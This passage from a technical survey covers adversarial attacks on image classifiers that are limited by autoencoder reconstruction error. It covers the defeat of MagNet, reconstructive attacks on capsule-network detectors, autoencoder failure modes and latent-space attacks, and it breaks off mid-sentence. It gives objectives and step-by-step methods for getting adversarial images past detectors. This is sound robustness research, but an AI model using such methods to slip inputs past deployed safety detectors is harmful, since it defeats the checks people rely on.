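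In those tests the attacker knew the classifier but knew nothing about MagNet. Meng and Chen reported that an attacker who knew the reformer's parameters could fool it every time. They proposed training many different autoencoders and picking one at random for each use. The attacker would then know how the defence works but not its exact parameters, which is called a *grey-box* setting.

Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *MagNet and "Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks" are Not Robust*, defeated the defence in this grey-box setting later the same year. They trained 32 autoencoders of their own, looked for images that would get past all of them, and submitted those images to a separately trained MagNet. Leaving aside the additional detectors for CIFAR-10, their attack minimises

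$$\|x' - x\|_2^2 + c\,\ell_c(x') + d \sum_j \max(e_j(x') - \tau_j,\, 0)$$

The first term keeps x' close to x. The second falls as the classifier's output on the reconstructions of x' moves towards the wrong label the attacker wants. In the third, e_j is the reconstruction error under the attacker's j-th autoencoder and τ_j is its threshold. This term is zero for any error below the threshold, so the attacker gains nothing by lowering the error further. A binary search sets the weights c and d.

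Carlini and Wagner chose thresholds that would reject 1% of ordinary images, ten times the share that the defender rejected on MNIST, so an image that passed their test was more likely to pass the defender's. Over 1,000 test images with randomly chosen target labels, the attack succeeded 99% of the time on MNIST and 100% on CIFAR-10. Getting past MagNet raised the average L2 distance from 1.64 to 2.25 on MNIST and from 0.30 to 0.45 on CIFAR-10. A distance of 0.45 is still only about a quarter of the distance from the center of the usual CIFAR-10 L∞ ball to a corner.

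Carlini and Wagner made the defender's test part of the attacker's budget by searching for the closest x' whose reconstruction error stayed under a threshold. They found many such images. This contradicts the assumption that adversarial examples lie off the manifold, at least if distance from the manifold is measured by the reconstruction error of MagNet's autoencoders.

Later work found attacks that needed less knowledge of MagNet. *On the Limitation of MagNet Defense against L1-based Adversarial Examples* (2018) reports that attacks limiting the total size of all pixel changes get past MagNet even when the attacker doesn't know that any defence is in place. *Nowhere to Hide* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) reports that MagNet caught every example from a one-step gradient attack of strength 32, but only 3% at strength 16.

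Simple geometry explains why small alterations are hard to catch. If the autoencoder rebuilds x' exactly as it rebuilds x, then

$$e(x') \le e(x) + \|x' - x\|$$

A change smaller than the gap between e(x) and τ therefore stays under the cap, even if it is random noise. In the diagonal example, an attacker who starts on the line can move up to 0.05 in any direction. A cap on reconstruction error restricts an attacker only when the closeness constraint allows changes that are large compared with τ.

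### The reconstructive attack

In *DARCCC*, Frosst, Sabour and Hinton (2018) tried a detector that uses the classifier's prediction, and designed an attack against that detector. Qin, Frosst and colleagues (2019) developed both further in *Detecting and Diagnosing Adversarial Images with Class-Conditional Capsule Reconstructions*.

The detector works best with a capsule network, a classifier whose last layer has a group of neurons, called a capsule, for each class. Each capsule outputs a list of numbers. Their overall magnitude indicates how strong the evidence for the class is, and the individual values describe the particular example, such as the slant of a digit. A second network takes the winning class's list, with the lists for all other classes set to zero, and generates an image from it. The classifier therefore acts as the encoder and the second network as the decoder.

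The reconstruction error is now ‖x − R(x)‖, where R(x) is the drawing, and it depends on the predicted class. If an attacker alters a 4 slightly so that the network classifies it as a 9, the network has to draw the image as a 9, and the drawing will not match a picture that still looks like a 4.

Qin and colleagues compared the capsule network with two convolutional networks, the standard type of image classifier. One of these, like the capsule network, reconstructed the image from only the neurons of the predicted class, and the other used its entire last hidden layer. For each network they set τ at the 95th percentile of the errors on ordinary validation images, so the detector wrongly flags 5% of them.

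Ordinary PGD ignores the detector. The reconstructive attack gives each round of PGD two updates. With δ = x' − x for the alteration and α for the step size, the first update raises the classifier's loss:

$$\delta \leftarrow \mathrm{clip}_\varepsilon\big(\delta + \beta\,\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_\delta\, \ell(f(x+\delta), y))\big)$$

The second lowers the reconstruction error, using the label that the network now predicts:

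$$\delta \leftarrow \mathrm{clip}_\varepsilon\big(\delta - (1-\beta)\,\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_\delta \|R(x+\delta) - (x+\delta)\|_2)\big)$$

In a targeted attack, the first update raises the probability of the target class instead. Clipping limits each pixel's change to ε, so the closeness constraint is a standard L∞ ball. The weight β divides the step between the two updates, and at β = 1 the attack is plain PGD. With α = 0.01 and β = 0.75, the first update moves each pixel by 0.0075 and the second by 0.0025. If both move a pixel in the same direction, it moves by 0.01 in total. If they move it in opposite directions, it moves by 0.005 in the direction that raises the loss.

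Neither update uses τ. Qin and colleagues applied the threshold afterwards, and counted an attack as undetected only if the network gave the wrong label and the reconstruction error was at most τ. They tuned β for each network and dataset to maximize the share of attacks that went undetected. The table gives these rates for targeted attacks on MNIST (ε = 0.3) and on SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers (ε = 0.1). The SVHN figures for plain PGD come from the appendix to their preprint.

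| Network | MNIST, plain PGD | MNIST, reconstructive | SVHN, plain PGD | SVHN, reconstructive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capsule network | 0% | 33.7% | 46% | 79.2% |
| Convolutional, drawing from predicted class | 0% | 68.1% | 90% | 97.9% |
| Convolutional, drawing from whole layer | 0% | 71.2% | 86% | 99.3% |

The perfect score against plain PGD on MNIST, like MagNet's early results, depended on the attacker ignoring the detector. On SVHN, the detector missed many attacks even under that condition. Qin and colleagues blame the L2 distance, which they think reflects visual similarity less well in colour photographs than in digits.

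Attacks on the capsule network succeeded less often when they also tried to avoid detection. Plain PGD produced the target label on 86% of the MNIST digits, while the reconstructive attack did so on only 50.7%. Frosst and colleagues had already found that putting enough weight on the reconstruction error to escape detection often made it impossible to change the capsule network's answer at all. Against the convolutional networks, the reconstructive attack still produced the target label on more than 95% of the digits. Attackers who had to work from a substitute network did much worse, with undetected rates between 1% and 11% on MNIST.

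The attacker's budget differs across the three classifiers in the table, because each network reconstructs images in its own way and has its own τ, and so defines a different perturbation set. A low rate can therefore mean either that the classifier resists attack or that its perturbation set is small. Because τ is set at the 95th percentile, about one ordinary image in twenty has an error above τ and falls outside its own perturbation set even when unaltered. An experimenter can avoid this by excluding those images or by capping the rise in error, e(x') − e(x), instead of the error itself.

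### Attacks that turn into the target class

Qin and colleagues found that many of the images that fooled the capsule network undetected no longer looked like the originals. In a random sample of successful attacks on SVHN, with 0 as the target and a larger ε of 25/255, many of the images made against the capsule network looked like zeros. This rarely happened with the convolutional networks. Attacks also succeeded more often between classes that look alike. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing, attackers could turn an ankle boot only into a sandal or a sneaker, but they could turn a shirt into a T-shirt, a pullover, a dress or a coat.

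The second update helps to explain the resemblance. Once the network classifies the image as a 0, this update moves the image towards the network's reconstruction of a 0, so if the reconstruction looks like a typical 0, the image will too. The network that reconstructs from its whole hidden layer constrains the attacker much less. That layer can carry enough detail to reconstruct the original digit even while the classifier gives a different label, so the error can be low without any resemblance to the target. The other convolutional network also reconstructs from the predicted class alone, yet attacks on it seldom came to look like the target, so conditioning on the class is not enough by itself. Qin and colleagues take the difference as a sign that capsule networks use features closer to those that people use.

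An image that has become a 0 is no longer an adversarial example, and Qin and colleagues write that a detector that lets such images through is arguably behaving correctly. The undetected rates in the table therefore overstate how badly the capsule network does. If half of its undetected MNIST images showed the target digit, for instance, the true rate would be about 17% instead of 33.7%. The size of the correction is unknown because Qin and colleagues report no human labels for these images, but they say in the preprint that some of the attacks are adversarial in the usual sense.

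In a follow-up, *Deflecting Adversarial Attacks*, Qin, Frosst and colleagues (2020) made this effect the goal of the defence. An attack is *deflected* if the altered image comes to look like the target class. They kept the threshold on reconstruction error and added two tests. The drawing for the predicted class must be closer to the input than the drawing for any other class, and the classifier must give that drawing the same label as the input. They then collected labels from five people for each of 1,500 SVHN images, some clean and some attacked within an L∞ limit of 16/255.

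People gave the target label to 69.7% of the black-box attack images that fooled the new network undetected, compared with 14.3% of those that fooled an ordinary convolutional network. This is much better evidence than a look at sample images, but the 69.7% covers only attacks that succeeded undetected. On SVHN, even the attack designed to evade the defence made the network output the target label in only 37% of black-box attempts, and fewer still also passed the three tests. White-box attacks changed the apparent digit less often. On CIFAR-10, attacked images did not reliably look like the target class, though they were much harder to identify than clean ones.

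A test that is useful to a defender may be a poor budget for measuring robustness. The defender wants every undetected attack to look like the target class, because the classifier is then correct. An experimenter measuring robustness needs images that all keep the original label. A reconstruction error that depends on the predicted class works against this, since it is low for images that look like the wrong label. With an autoencoder that ignores the classifier's answer, x' only has to look like some digit. In both cases the closeness constraint has to preserve the label, and Tramèr and colleagues showed that the limit of 0.3 on MNIST doesn't do so reliably.

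### The same penalty in contrastive explanations

An attack fails if it changes the class the input appears to belong to, but such a change can help explain a classifier's answer. Dhurandhar and colleagues explain the answer partly by what is missing from the input. For a picture of a 3, they look for the smallest addition that would make the classifier answer something else. In one example, the addition is a short horizontal line at the top, which would turn the 3 into a 5. They conclude that the picture is a 3 partly because this line is absent, and they call such a missing feature a *pertinent negative*.

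They find the addition δ by minimising

$$c\,h(x+\delta) + \beta\|\delta\|_1 + \|\delta\|_2^2 + \gamma\,\|x + \delta - D(E(x+\delta))\|_2^2$$

Here h falls as another class's score overtakes the original class's, and stops falling once the lead reaches a chosen margin. The next two terms keep the addition small and confined to few pixels. (This β is unrelated to the weight in the reconstructive attack.) The last term is the squared reconstruction error. The search may only brighten pixels, because a black pixel in MNIST is empty background.

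This is almost the same problem as the attack on MagNet, which also combines a penalty on reconstruction error with terms for closeness and the classifier's answer. But here the result is useful only if a person can see why the answer changes. Dhurandhar and colleagues ran the search with and without the autoencoder, and in both cases the added pixels changed the classifier's answer every time. With the autoencoder, the stroke that turns a 4 into a 9 was much more pronounced, and so was the change from a 7 to a 9. These are a few illustrative pictures, with no test of how people read them, but they fit the results for capsule networks. Penalising reconstruction error steers the search away from scattered pixels and towards strokes that change what the picture shows.

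Dhurandhar and colleagues left out the penalty, by setting γ to zero, in their two other applications. They didn't need it for company invoices because they judged every allowed combination of features to be plausible. The other application used brain scans from 293 people, too few to train a good autoencoder for data with so many dimensions. A budget based on reconstruction error requires enough data to learn what realistic inputs look like.

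### Caps, penalties and alternating steps

An attacker can limit reconstruction error with a hard cap, with a penalty or with alternating steps. A hard cap defines exactly which inputs are allowed, so two laboratories with the same autoencoder, τ and ε search the same set of inputs. The drawback is that PGD needs a projection onto that set. This is easy in the diagonal example, where a point 0.12 from the line only has to move 0.07 towards it to satisfy τ = 0.05. With a real autoencoder, the attacker can take gradient steps to lower e below τ, but these may not lead to the nearest allowed point and may leave the L_p ball.

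A penalty avoids the projection by adding the reconstruction error to the objective with some weight λ. The difficulty is that the same weight allows different errors for different inputs. Suppose that, in the diagonal example, the classifier's loss rises by g for each unit of distance t from the line. With a squared penalty, the attacker maximises

$$g\,t - \lambda t^2$$

and stops at t = g/(2λ). With λ = 10, this gives an error of 0.05 for an input with g = 1 and 0.15 for one with g = 3. The more easily the classifier errs off the manifold, the less realistic the resulting attack will be.

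Carlini and Wagner's version of the penalty avoids this problem because it penalizes only the error above the threshold. With λ = 10 and τ = 0.05, each unit of error above 0.05 adds 10 to the penalty and gains the attacker only 1 or 3, so the attacker stops at 0.05 in both cases. The penalty gives the same answer as a hard cap when λ exceeds g. The attacker doesn't know g in advance, and it varies from input to input, so the attack uses a binary search to set λ.

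Qin and colleagues alternate between steps on the loss and steps on the reconstruction error. Each step uses only the signs of its gradient, and β fixes how far it moves a pixel, so the two quantities need no common scale. They also tried a single step on a weighted sum of the two, which was weaker in their 2019 experiments, but the difference was slight in 2020. The difference probably arises because the larger gradient in a sum decides the direction for each pixel, and the smaller one may have no effect.

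Combining several aims can also hurt the attack. In the 2020 study, the attacker had to get past three tests, but the attack worked best when it gave no weight to one of them, the comparison with the drawings for other classes. Qin and colleagues suggest that the drawings share some information, so pushing the other drawings away from the image conflicts with keeping the right one close.

Penalties and alternating steps guide the search but don't guarantee that the final image satisfies e(x') ≤ τ. The experimenter has to check both limits at the end, as Qin and colleagues did with their threshold and their clip. Dhurandhar and colleagues had no threshold. Among the candidates that changed the classifier's answer, they kept the one with the smallest change in pixels, whatever its reconstruction error. That is reasonable for an explanation, but it would leave an attack's budget undefined.

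A poorly chosen weight on reconstruction error makes a model look safer than it is. If the weight is too low, the search ends at images that the check rejects, and if it is too high, the search stays near images that the classifier labels correctly. In either case the experimenter records a failed attack, although the perturbation set may contain many images that the classifier mislabels.

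## What a low reconstruction error does and does not guarantee

A cap on reconstruction error can allow unrealistic inputs that the autoencoder reconstructs well and exclude realistic inputs that it reconstructs badly. Researchers have found many cases of both.

### Flat places in the density

For a denoising autoencoder trained with little noise, e(x) is proportional to the length of the gradient of log p. A zero gradient means only that the density is flat at x, which may be a peak, a trough, or a saddle point, where the density rises in some directions and falls in others.

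An autoencoder can reconstruct an input perfectly even where data are rare. Suppose the data are single numbers in two equal clusters, centred at −1 and 1, each with a standard deviation of 0.25. The density at 0 is about 1,500 times lower than at the centre of a cluster, but the best possible denoising autoencoder still maps 0 to itself, because it outputs an average of the possible clean inputs, and those on either side of 0 balance. Alain and Bengio explain that such a point exists between any two dense regions because the shift D(E(x)) − x points towards one region on one side of the gap and towards the other on the other side, so it must change direction somewhere in between.

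An attacker who uses gradient descent to lower e can end up in such a trough. In this example, with little training noise, the search ends at 0 if it starts within 0.13 of 0, and at the centre of a cluster if it starts anywhere else between the clusters.

In principle the experimenter can tell a peak from a trough by how the reconstruction responds to a small change in x. Near a peak the reconstruction moves less than x does, because the autoencoder pulls inputs back, and near a trough it moves more. Alain and Bengio derive the rule

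$$\frac{\partial D(E(x))}{\partial x} \approx I + \sigma^2\, \nabla^2 \log p(x)$$

where I is the identity matrix and ∇² log p contains the second derivatives. For an MNIST digit this is a matrix of 784 × 784 numbers, and the attacks on MagNet and on capsule networks included no such check.

### Perfect reconstruction far from the data

Bouman and Heskes (2025), in *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection Are Unreliable*, prove that the error can be zero at any distance from the data. They begin with principal component analysis, which finds the d directions along which the data vary most and describes each input by its position along them. Let these directions be the columns of a matrix V. They have length 1 and are perpendicular to one another, so VᵀV = I. With the data centred on their mean, the encoder is E(x) = Vᵀx and the decoder is D(z) = Vz. Now take any point a = Vc in the learned subspace:

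$$D(E(a)) = V V^{\top} V c = V c = a$$

The reconstruction error is zero for any c, and increasing the length of c moves a away from the data. To find a point far from all the training data, Bouman and Heskes start at the outer edge of the data's projection onto the subspace and move outwards.

The same holds for a linear autoencoder, a network without non-linear units. Its best weights define the same subspace, though the code may use different coordinates. The decoder undoes the change of coordinates, so the reconstruction is again a.

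If all the data lie on the line segment between (0, 0) and (1, 1), the learned subspace is the infinite line through those points. The point (10, 10) then has zero reconstruction error, although the nearest data point is 12.7 away. By reconstruction error alone, (10, 10) looks more realistic than (0.6, 0.4), which is close to the data but has an error of 0.14.

Non-linear networks can behave the same way. Most use ReLU units, which leave positive values unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. A unit that is active for all the data on the diagonal is still active at (10, 10), so a simple ReLU autoencoder still reconstructs the line perfectly in that direction. Bouman and Heskes suggest that larger networks also act as linear functions beyond the edge of the data, because no further units switch on or off there.

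They tested this on small synthetic tables with two columns. The points came from one normal distribution, from two, or from around a parabola, and the autoencoder compressed each point to a single number. With ReLU units, near-perfect reconstruction extended well outside the data. For the single cluster, the error there was lower than in much of the area the data occupied. Sigmoid units, which level off for large inputs, did not extend low error outward like this. But with two clusters, both kinds of network had an area of low error in the gap between them.

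Bouman and Heskes trained a convolutional autoencoder with a two-number code on images of the digits 4, 5 and 7. They then decoded a grid of points in latent space and measured how well the autoencoder reconstructed the resulting images. One point, far from the codes of the training digits, produced an image that resembled none of the three digits. The autoencoder reconstructed this image with a squared error of 0.014, while its lowest error on any training digit was 8.47. A second autoencoder, trained on 0 and 1, reconstructed a blend of the two digits with an error of 0.022, while its error on real digits was at least 1.61.

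These gaps are so wide partly because two numbers can't describe a real digit well. Still, any threshold τ loose enough to admit real digits also admits both artificial images. One low-error region, at the edge of the 1s, was not a fault, because it decoded to an unusually slanted 1. The fault appeared only in some runs, depending on the digits chosen and the random starting weights. Low-error regions also sometimes vanished after one pass through the training data and came back after the next.

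Ordinary outliers can also have low reconstruction errors, even when nobody has searched for inputs that do. In *Autoencoding Under Normalization Constraints*, Yoon, Noh and Park (2021) trained an autoencoder on MNIST that also reconstructed plain black images, characters from other alphabets and fragments of digits. It failed to reconstruct a picture of a shirt, so it had not simply learned to copy its input.

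The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen outlier has a higher reconstruction error than a randomly chosen ordinary input, so guessing gives 0.5. With CIFAR-10 photographs as the ordinary inputs, an autoencoder's AUC was 1.0 for random noise, 0.175 for photographed house numbers and 0.006 for plain grey images. The autoencoder therefore rebuilt house numbers better than the kind of photograph it had trained on in more than four comparisons out of five. A VAE's AUC for house numbers was only slightly higher, at 0.191. A low error therefore rules out random noise but not plain images, which are easy to rebuild whatever they show.

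A closeness constraint removes remote points such as (10, 10) from S(x). It may not remove images in the gap between two classes, because an attacker moving from one class toward the other has to pass through that gap.

### Small changes that raise the error

A low reconstruction error means that an image is close to something the autoencoder's decoder can produce, which does not guarantee that the image is realistic. Many image generators are latent diffusion models, which produce a latent code and use an autoencoder's decoder to turn it into a picture. The generator's own autoencoder therefore tends to reconstruct its pictures more accurately than it reconstructs photographs, and some detectors of AI-generated images treat a low error as a sign that an image is synthetic.

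In *Training-Free Reconstruction-Based AI-Generated Image Detectors Are Inherently Vulnerable to Adversarial Examples*, Demchenko, Ricker and Fischer (2026) altered generated images to raise their reconstruction error. They used 300 images from three generators, 100 real photographs, three detectors and three autoencoders. The attack took 20 steps of projected gradient descent (PGD) in an L∞ ball. One version pushed the latent code as far as possible from the original. The other directly raised the distance between the image and its reconstruction, measured by LPIPS, which is computed from the internal activations of a neural network. At a radius of 3 or 4 brightness levels out of 255, the detectors did no better than guessing. Attacks aimed at one autoencoder also worked against detectors that used another.

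The altered images still showed the same scenes, so a cap on reconstruction error can exclude an image whose content has not changed. It is unclear whether people would notice the changes. Demchenko and colleagues used automatic similarity scores instead of human judges, and Redgrave and Czajka's participants recognised most alterations at 4 levels. The detectors measured error with LPIPS, so the study does not show how much pixel error would rise.

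For an error measured in pixels, the triangle inequality gives

$$e(x') \le e(x) + \|x' - x\| + \|D(E(x')) - D(E(x))\|$$

A small change to the input can sharply raise the reconstruction error only if it moves the reconstruction far, in which case the autoencoder itself has adversarial examples.

Tabacof, Tavares and Valle (2016), in *Adversarial Images for Variational Autoencoders*, looked for such examples on MNIST and SVHN. They took an original image and an unrelated target, and searched for a small change δ that would make the autoencoder rebuild the original as the target. Working on the reconstruction directly only blurred it, so they matched the latent codes by minimising

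$$\Delta\big(E(x+\delta),\, E(x_{\text{target}})\big) + C\,\|\delta\|$$

where Δ measures the difference between two codes (for a VAE, the KL divergence between the two clouds) and C sets the price of distortion. They ran 100 values of C on each of 25 pairs of images. Changes small enough to fool a classifier left the reconstruction almost untouched, and each step towards the target took a roughly proportional increase in distortion. With a carefully chosen C, they did find inputs that still resembled the original while the reconstruction approached the target.

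Kos, Fischer and Song (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Generative Models*, had more success attacking the reconstruction itself, and extended the attacks to photographs of faces. They imagine two people who save bandwidth by sending only latent codes. An attacker gives the sender a picture of a kitten, and the receiver's decoder turns the picture's code into a request for money.

If an altered 3 still looks like a 3 to people but the autoencoder reconstructs it as a 7, its reconstruction error is high and the cap excludes it. The attacker then cannot use the image, and the classifier is never tested on it.

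### Checks against human judgement

Software testers use programs that alter images until a classifier makes a mistake, and some have used autoencoders to discard altered images that no longer belong to the classifier's task. Dola, Dwyer and Soffa (2021), in *Distribution-Aware Testing of Neural Networks Using Generative Models*, screened the output of three such programs with a VAE. Its decoder returns a mean and a spread for every pixel, which give the probability of reconstructing the input. They chose the probability threshold that best separated the kind of data the VAE was trained on from an unrelated dataset (MNIST digits from pictures of clothing, and SVHN house numbers from CIFAR-10 photographs). On average, 42% of the generated images failed the test, including every image from one program, DeepConcolic.

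Dola and colleagues then added the VAE's probability to the objective of another program, DeepXplore, much as an attacker adds a penalty on reconstruction error. On MNIST, this produced 5.6 times as many valid images. But they used the same VAE to guide the search and to decide which images were valid, so the gain does not show that people would find the images more realistic.

Riccio and Tonella (2022), in *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, compared such verdicts with those of 220 people recruited online. They tested Dola and colleagues' validator and SelfOracle, which rejects an image if a VAE's ordinary reconstruction error exceeds a threshold that almost all training images meet. Five programs generated 100 images each for MNIST and for SVHN, and four of them generated 20 each for ImageNet. Two participants labeled each image or marked it invalid,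 and Riccio and Tonella discarded images on which the two disagreed about validity.

They report 78% agreement between validators and people, and call this a good match. However, most of the images were valid, so a test that accepted every image would also have agreed with people most of the time. The last row of the table gives that test's score, calculated from their counts.

| Agreement with people, averaged over programs | MNIST | SVHN | ImageNet |
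|---|---|---|---|
| Validator of Dola and colleagues | 67% | 70% | 87% |
| SelfOracle | 83% | 76% | 87% |
| Accepting every image | 96% | 81% | 87% |

Neither validator beat this trivial rule on any dataset. On MNIST, both validators accepted all 19 images that people rejected, and people accepted every image that the validators rejected. Most of the disagreement came from images made by DeepXplore, on which SelfOracle agreed with people only 16% of the time. DeepXplore often leaves the background not quite black. People ignore that, but the VAE was trained only on black backgrounds and reconstructed such images badly. DeepXplore also turned some digits almost entirely white or black. These unrecognisable images probably passed because plain images are easy to reconstruct.

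On SVHN, the validators rejected nearly all the black-and-white outlines that one program drew. But people agreed with one another about 76 of these outlines, and recognised house numbers in 46 of them. On ImageNet, both validators accepted every image, including some that people saw as jumbles of unrelated parts. Riccio and Tonella think that a VAE trained on such varied photographs learns enough edges and textures to rebuild almost any image.

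Validity also doesn't guarantee that an image has kept its original label. Every SVHN test started from a 5, but on average only 38% of the valid images still showed one. Both validators accepted all the SVHN images from SINVAD, a program that alters the latent codes of a generative model, but only 9% of them still showed a 5.

### Repairs

A narrower bottleneck keeps the autoencoder from copying whatever it receives. Yoon and colleagues found that an autoencoder with a three-number code for two-dimensional data came close to copying every input. But narrowing the code does not stop extrapolation. The autoencoder for the diagonal has a one-number code, the narrowest possible, and still rebuilds (10, 10). A very narrow code also makes real inputs harder to rebuild, so the experimenter has to raise τ, which lets the attacker add more noise.

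Another repair adds a penalty for unusual latent codes. Bouman and Heskes describe a version by Denouden and colleagues that uses the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a code lies from the average code in units of the data's own spread. If the data are spread evenly along the diagonal, the code of (1, 1) is 1.7 standard deviations from the average and that of (10, 10) is 33, so the penalty easily excludes (10, 10). The penalty fails when the data form two clusters. If their codes lie at −1 and 1, the average is 0, so the penalty is lowest midway between them, where there are no data.

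A model of the codes with a separate peak for each cluster would fix that example. It would not detect an unrealistic input whose code falls among those of real data, which can happen because many different inputs share a code. Bouman and Heskes conclude from their experiments that distances and densities in latent space do not always help.

Yoon and colleagues changed the training instead. Their normalised autoencoder treats the squared error as an energy, meaning that it defines a probability density which is high where the error is low:

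$$p(x) = \frac{1}{\Omega}\exp\!\left(-\frac{e(x)^2}{T}\right), \qquad \Omega = \int \exp\!\left(-\frac{e(x)^2}{T}\right)dx$$

T is a constant that sets how quickly the density falls as the error grows. Dividing by Ω makes the total probability 1. Training then minimises

$$\mathbb{E}[e(x)^2] + T \log \Omega$$

The first term is the usual reconstruction error. The second penalises low error everywhere, so the autoencoder can keep its error low only where there are data. An autoencoder that reconstructs the whole infinite diagonal perfectly has an infinite Ω, so this objective rules it out.

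Nobody can compute Ω directly for images, so Yoon and colleagues draw samples from the model's own density at each training step and raise the error on them while lowering it on real data. If the autoencoder rebuilds some kind of outlier well, that outlier has a high density, appears among the samples and becomes harder to rebuild. The sampler moves in noisy steps towards lower error, and if it starts from training images, it may never reach a distant region of low error. Yoon and colleagues therefore first search the latent space for codes whose decoded images have low error, and start the sampler from those images.

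In one test, the model was trained on nine of the ten MNIST digits and the tenth was treated as the outlier. Its average AUC was 0.955, compared with 0.677 for an ordinary autoencoder. With two more common ways of starting the sampler, the model's average AUC was only 0.679 and 0.682. For telling house numbers from CIFAR-10 images, the AUC rose from 0.175 with the ordinary autoencoder to 0.920, and for telling plain grey images from CIFAR-10 images, it rose from 0.006 to 0.963.

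Of the three repairs, this one has the best evidence and deals with both distant points and gaps. But it makes training slower and less stable, and removes only the faults the sampler finds. The outliers in these tests were ready-made images, whereas an attacker searches for the exceptions, so a high average AUC does not show that the cap would hold against PGD.

### Results depend on the autoencoder

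The choice of autoencoder can change which images pass, because each trained autoencoder defines its own perturbation set. Dola and colleagues repeated their screening with PixelCNN++, a model that predicts each pixel from those before it. PixelCNN++ rejected all the MNIST images from a program called DLFuzz, whereas the VAE had rejected 36% to 46% of them for three classifiers and under 1% for a fourth.

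Two validators that use the same type of model can give different results for the same images. The two in Riccio and Tonella's study used VAEs with nearly the same architecture, trained on the same images, but their training objectives and methods of setting the threshold differed. One accepted 51% of DeepXplore's SVHN images and the other accepted 99%.

Autoencoders also differ in how easily an attacker can manipulate them. Gondim-Ribeiro, Tabacof and Valle (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks on Variational Autoencoders*, scored resistance from 0 to 100 by how much distortion it took to bring the reconstruction close to a chosen target. Against attacks on the latent code, scores on SVHN ranged from 9 to 96. A simple VAE scored 19, and DRAW scored 96. DRAW is a VAE that builds an image in 16 steps, attending to one part at a time.

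Retraining the autoencoder can raise or lower a classifier's accuracy under a reconstruction-error limit, even if the classifier doesn't change. Publishing the autoencoder's weights makes a result repeatable, and running the attack with several separately trained autoencoders would show how much the result depends on which one is used.

The experimenter can also require a low error under all the autoencoders at once, as Carlini and Wagner did when they attacked MagNet. This removes inputs that only one autoencoder happens to rebuild well, but not inputs that all of them rebuild well, such as plain images. It also rejects a larger number of realistic images, because an image is excluded if any one autoencoder fails on it. Having people label a sample of images from both sides of the threshold would measure how often unrealistic images are accepted and realistic ones are rejected.

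## Searching for attacks in an autoencoder's latent space

An attacker who changes pixels under a cap on reconstruction error cannot easily return to the perturbation set after a step that leaves it. Searching in latent space avoids this problem because the attacker changes the code E(x) instead, and can keep that change within the latent radius η just by clipping or shrinking it.

### The search step by step

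Swain, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *SPAT*, give a general recipe. They join the decoder and the classifier into a single network f(D(z)), which takes a code and returns a label, and then run an existing attack on that network as if codes were its ordinary inputs. With PGD, the attacker does the following:

1. Encode the original as z₀ = E(x) and start from z = z₀.
2. Decode z to get an image x' = D(z), and compute the classifier's loss ℓ(f(x'), y).
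3. Work out how the loss changes with each pixel, and from that how it changes with each number in the code.
4. Move the code in the direction that raises the loss, and clip it so that it stays within η of z₀.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, then return D(z).

The third step uses the chain rule. Let J be the decoder's Jacobian, a matrix with a row for each pixel and a column for each latent coordinate. Each entry is the rate at which one pixel changes as one coordinate changes. Then

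$$\nabla_z\, \ell = J^{\top}\, \nabla_{x'}\, \ell$$

and if η limits each coordinate separately, the update is

$$z \leftarrow \mathrm{clip}_{[z_0-\eta,\; z_0+\eta]}\big(z + \alpha\, \mathrm{sign}(J^{\top} \nabla_{x'} \ell)\big)$$

In the digit model of Stutz and colleagues, a code has ten coordinates and η is 0.3. If increasing a coordinate always raises the loss, then with α = 0.1 it moves from 0.9 to 1.2 in three steps and stays there, where clipping holds it. The attacker clips ten numbers instead of 784, but each step also requires a forward and a backward pass through the decoder.

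This recipe can change the true label, since the ball around the code of a 3 may contain codes that decode to a 5. To address this, Stutz and colleagues trained a separate model for each class, which takes a lot of computation when there are many classes. Swain and colleagues use one autoencoder and add a classification loss on the code during training to push the codes of different classes apart. They show that this separates the codes of MNIST digits better. But they scored the attacked images only by LPIPS and did not ask people to label them, so it is unclear how often the attacks preserved the true labels.

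### Early generative attacks

The first latent attacks used generative adversarial networks (GANs) instead of autoencoders. A GAN trains a generator, which turns random codes into images, against a second network that tries to tell those images from real ones. It has no encoder, so Zhao, Dua and Singh (2017), in *Generating Natural Adversarial Examples*, trained a separate network, the inverter, to find a code for a given image. They then looked for the nearest code that changes the classifier's answer:

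$$z^* = \arg\min_z \|z - E(x)\| \quad \text{such that} \quad f(D(z)) \neq f(x)$$

E is the inverter and D is the generator. This version has no fixed η. It draws thousands of random codes near E(x), decodes them, runs the classifier on the results, and widens the range until some output changes. The search needs no gradients, so it also works on classifiers that have none, such as random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees. It also works on text, where an imperceptible change is impossible. In one example, changing "The man is walking his dog" to "The man is walking by the dog" changed a classifier's output on whether the sentence contradicted another one.

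On 100 MNIST digits, the nearest successful code was at an average distance of 1.24 from the starting code for a random forest with 90% accuracy, and 1.61 for LeNet, a small neural network with 99% accuracy. The images looked less like handwriting when the attacker had to go further. In a pilot study with 20 digits and 13 responses to each question, people judged 88% of the images made against the random forest to look handwritten, compared with 71% of those made against LeNet.

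Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that they assume small changes in the code preserve the class, and that in some cases the result looked like another class. For example, to make a classifier label a photograph of a church "tower", the search sometimes sharpened the roof. Other times it turned a tree into a tower, which arguably made "tower" a correct label.

In *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models*, Song, Kushman and colleagues (2018) searched without an original image. Their generator takes a code and a class, so the attacker can choose a class, such as the digit 3, and search for a code whose image the classifier labels as something else. To keep the search from returning the same image every time, the objective penalizes moving far from a starting code, which is random and doesn't come from a real image. Another term rewards images that a second classifier,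 trained with the generator, still assigns to the chosen class.

With no original label to rely on, Song and colleagues paid five online workers to label each image and took the majority vote. They attacked an MNIST network that had been proven to misclassify at most 5.8% of digits when each pixel changes by up to 0.1. Of the images they generated to fool this network, people gave 88.8% the requested label. The two percentages are not comparable, because the proof covers all digits in a dataset, while the 88.8% covers only images selected because the network got them wrong. The 88.8% measures how often people saw the requested digit in those images, which varied greatly by class. People accepted 96.3% of the images meant to be 8s but only 57.3% of those meant to be 1s.

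People could also usually recognise the generated digits as artificial. When shown one beside a real digit, they picked out the generated one 78.2% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They picked out PGD images with ε raised to 0.2, which fooled the network about as often, 87.6% of the time. The latent search therefore produced more natural images than a large pixel change did, but it required 50,000 human judgements for one network.

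### The size of a latent step in pixels

A latent radius seems to replace the pixel radius, but the amount of visible change it allows depends on the decoder. For a small step δ in the code,

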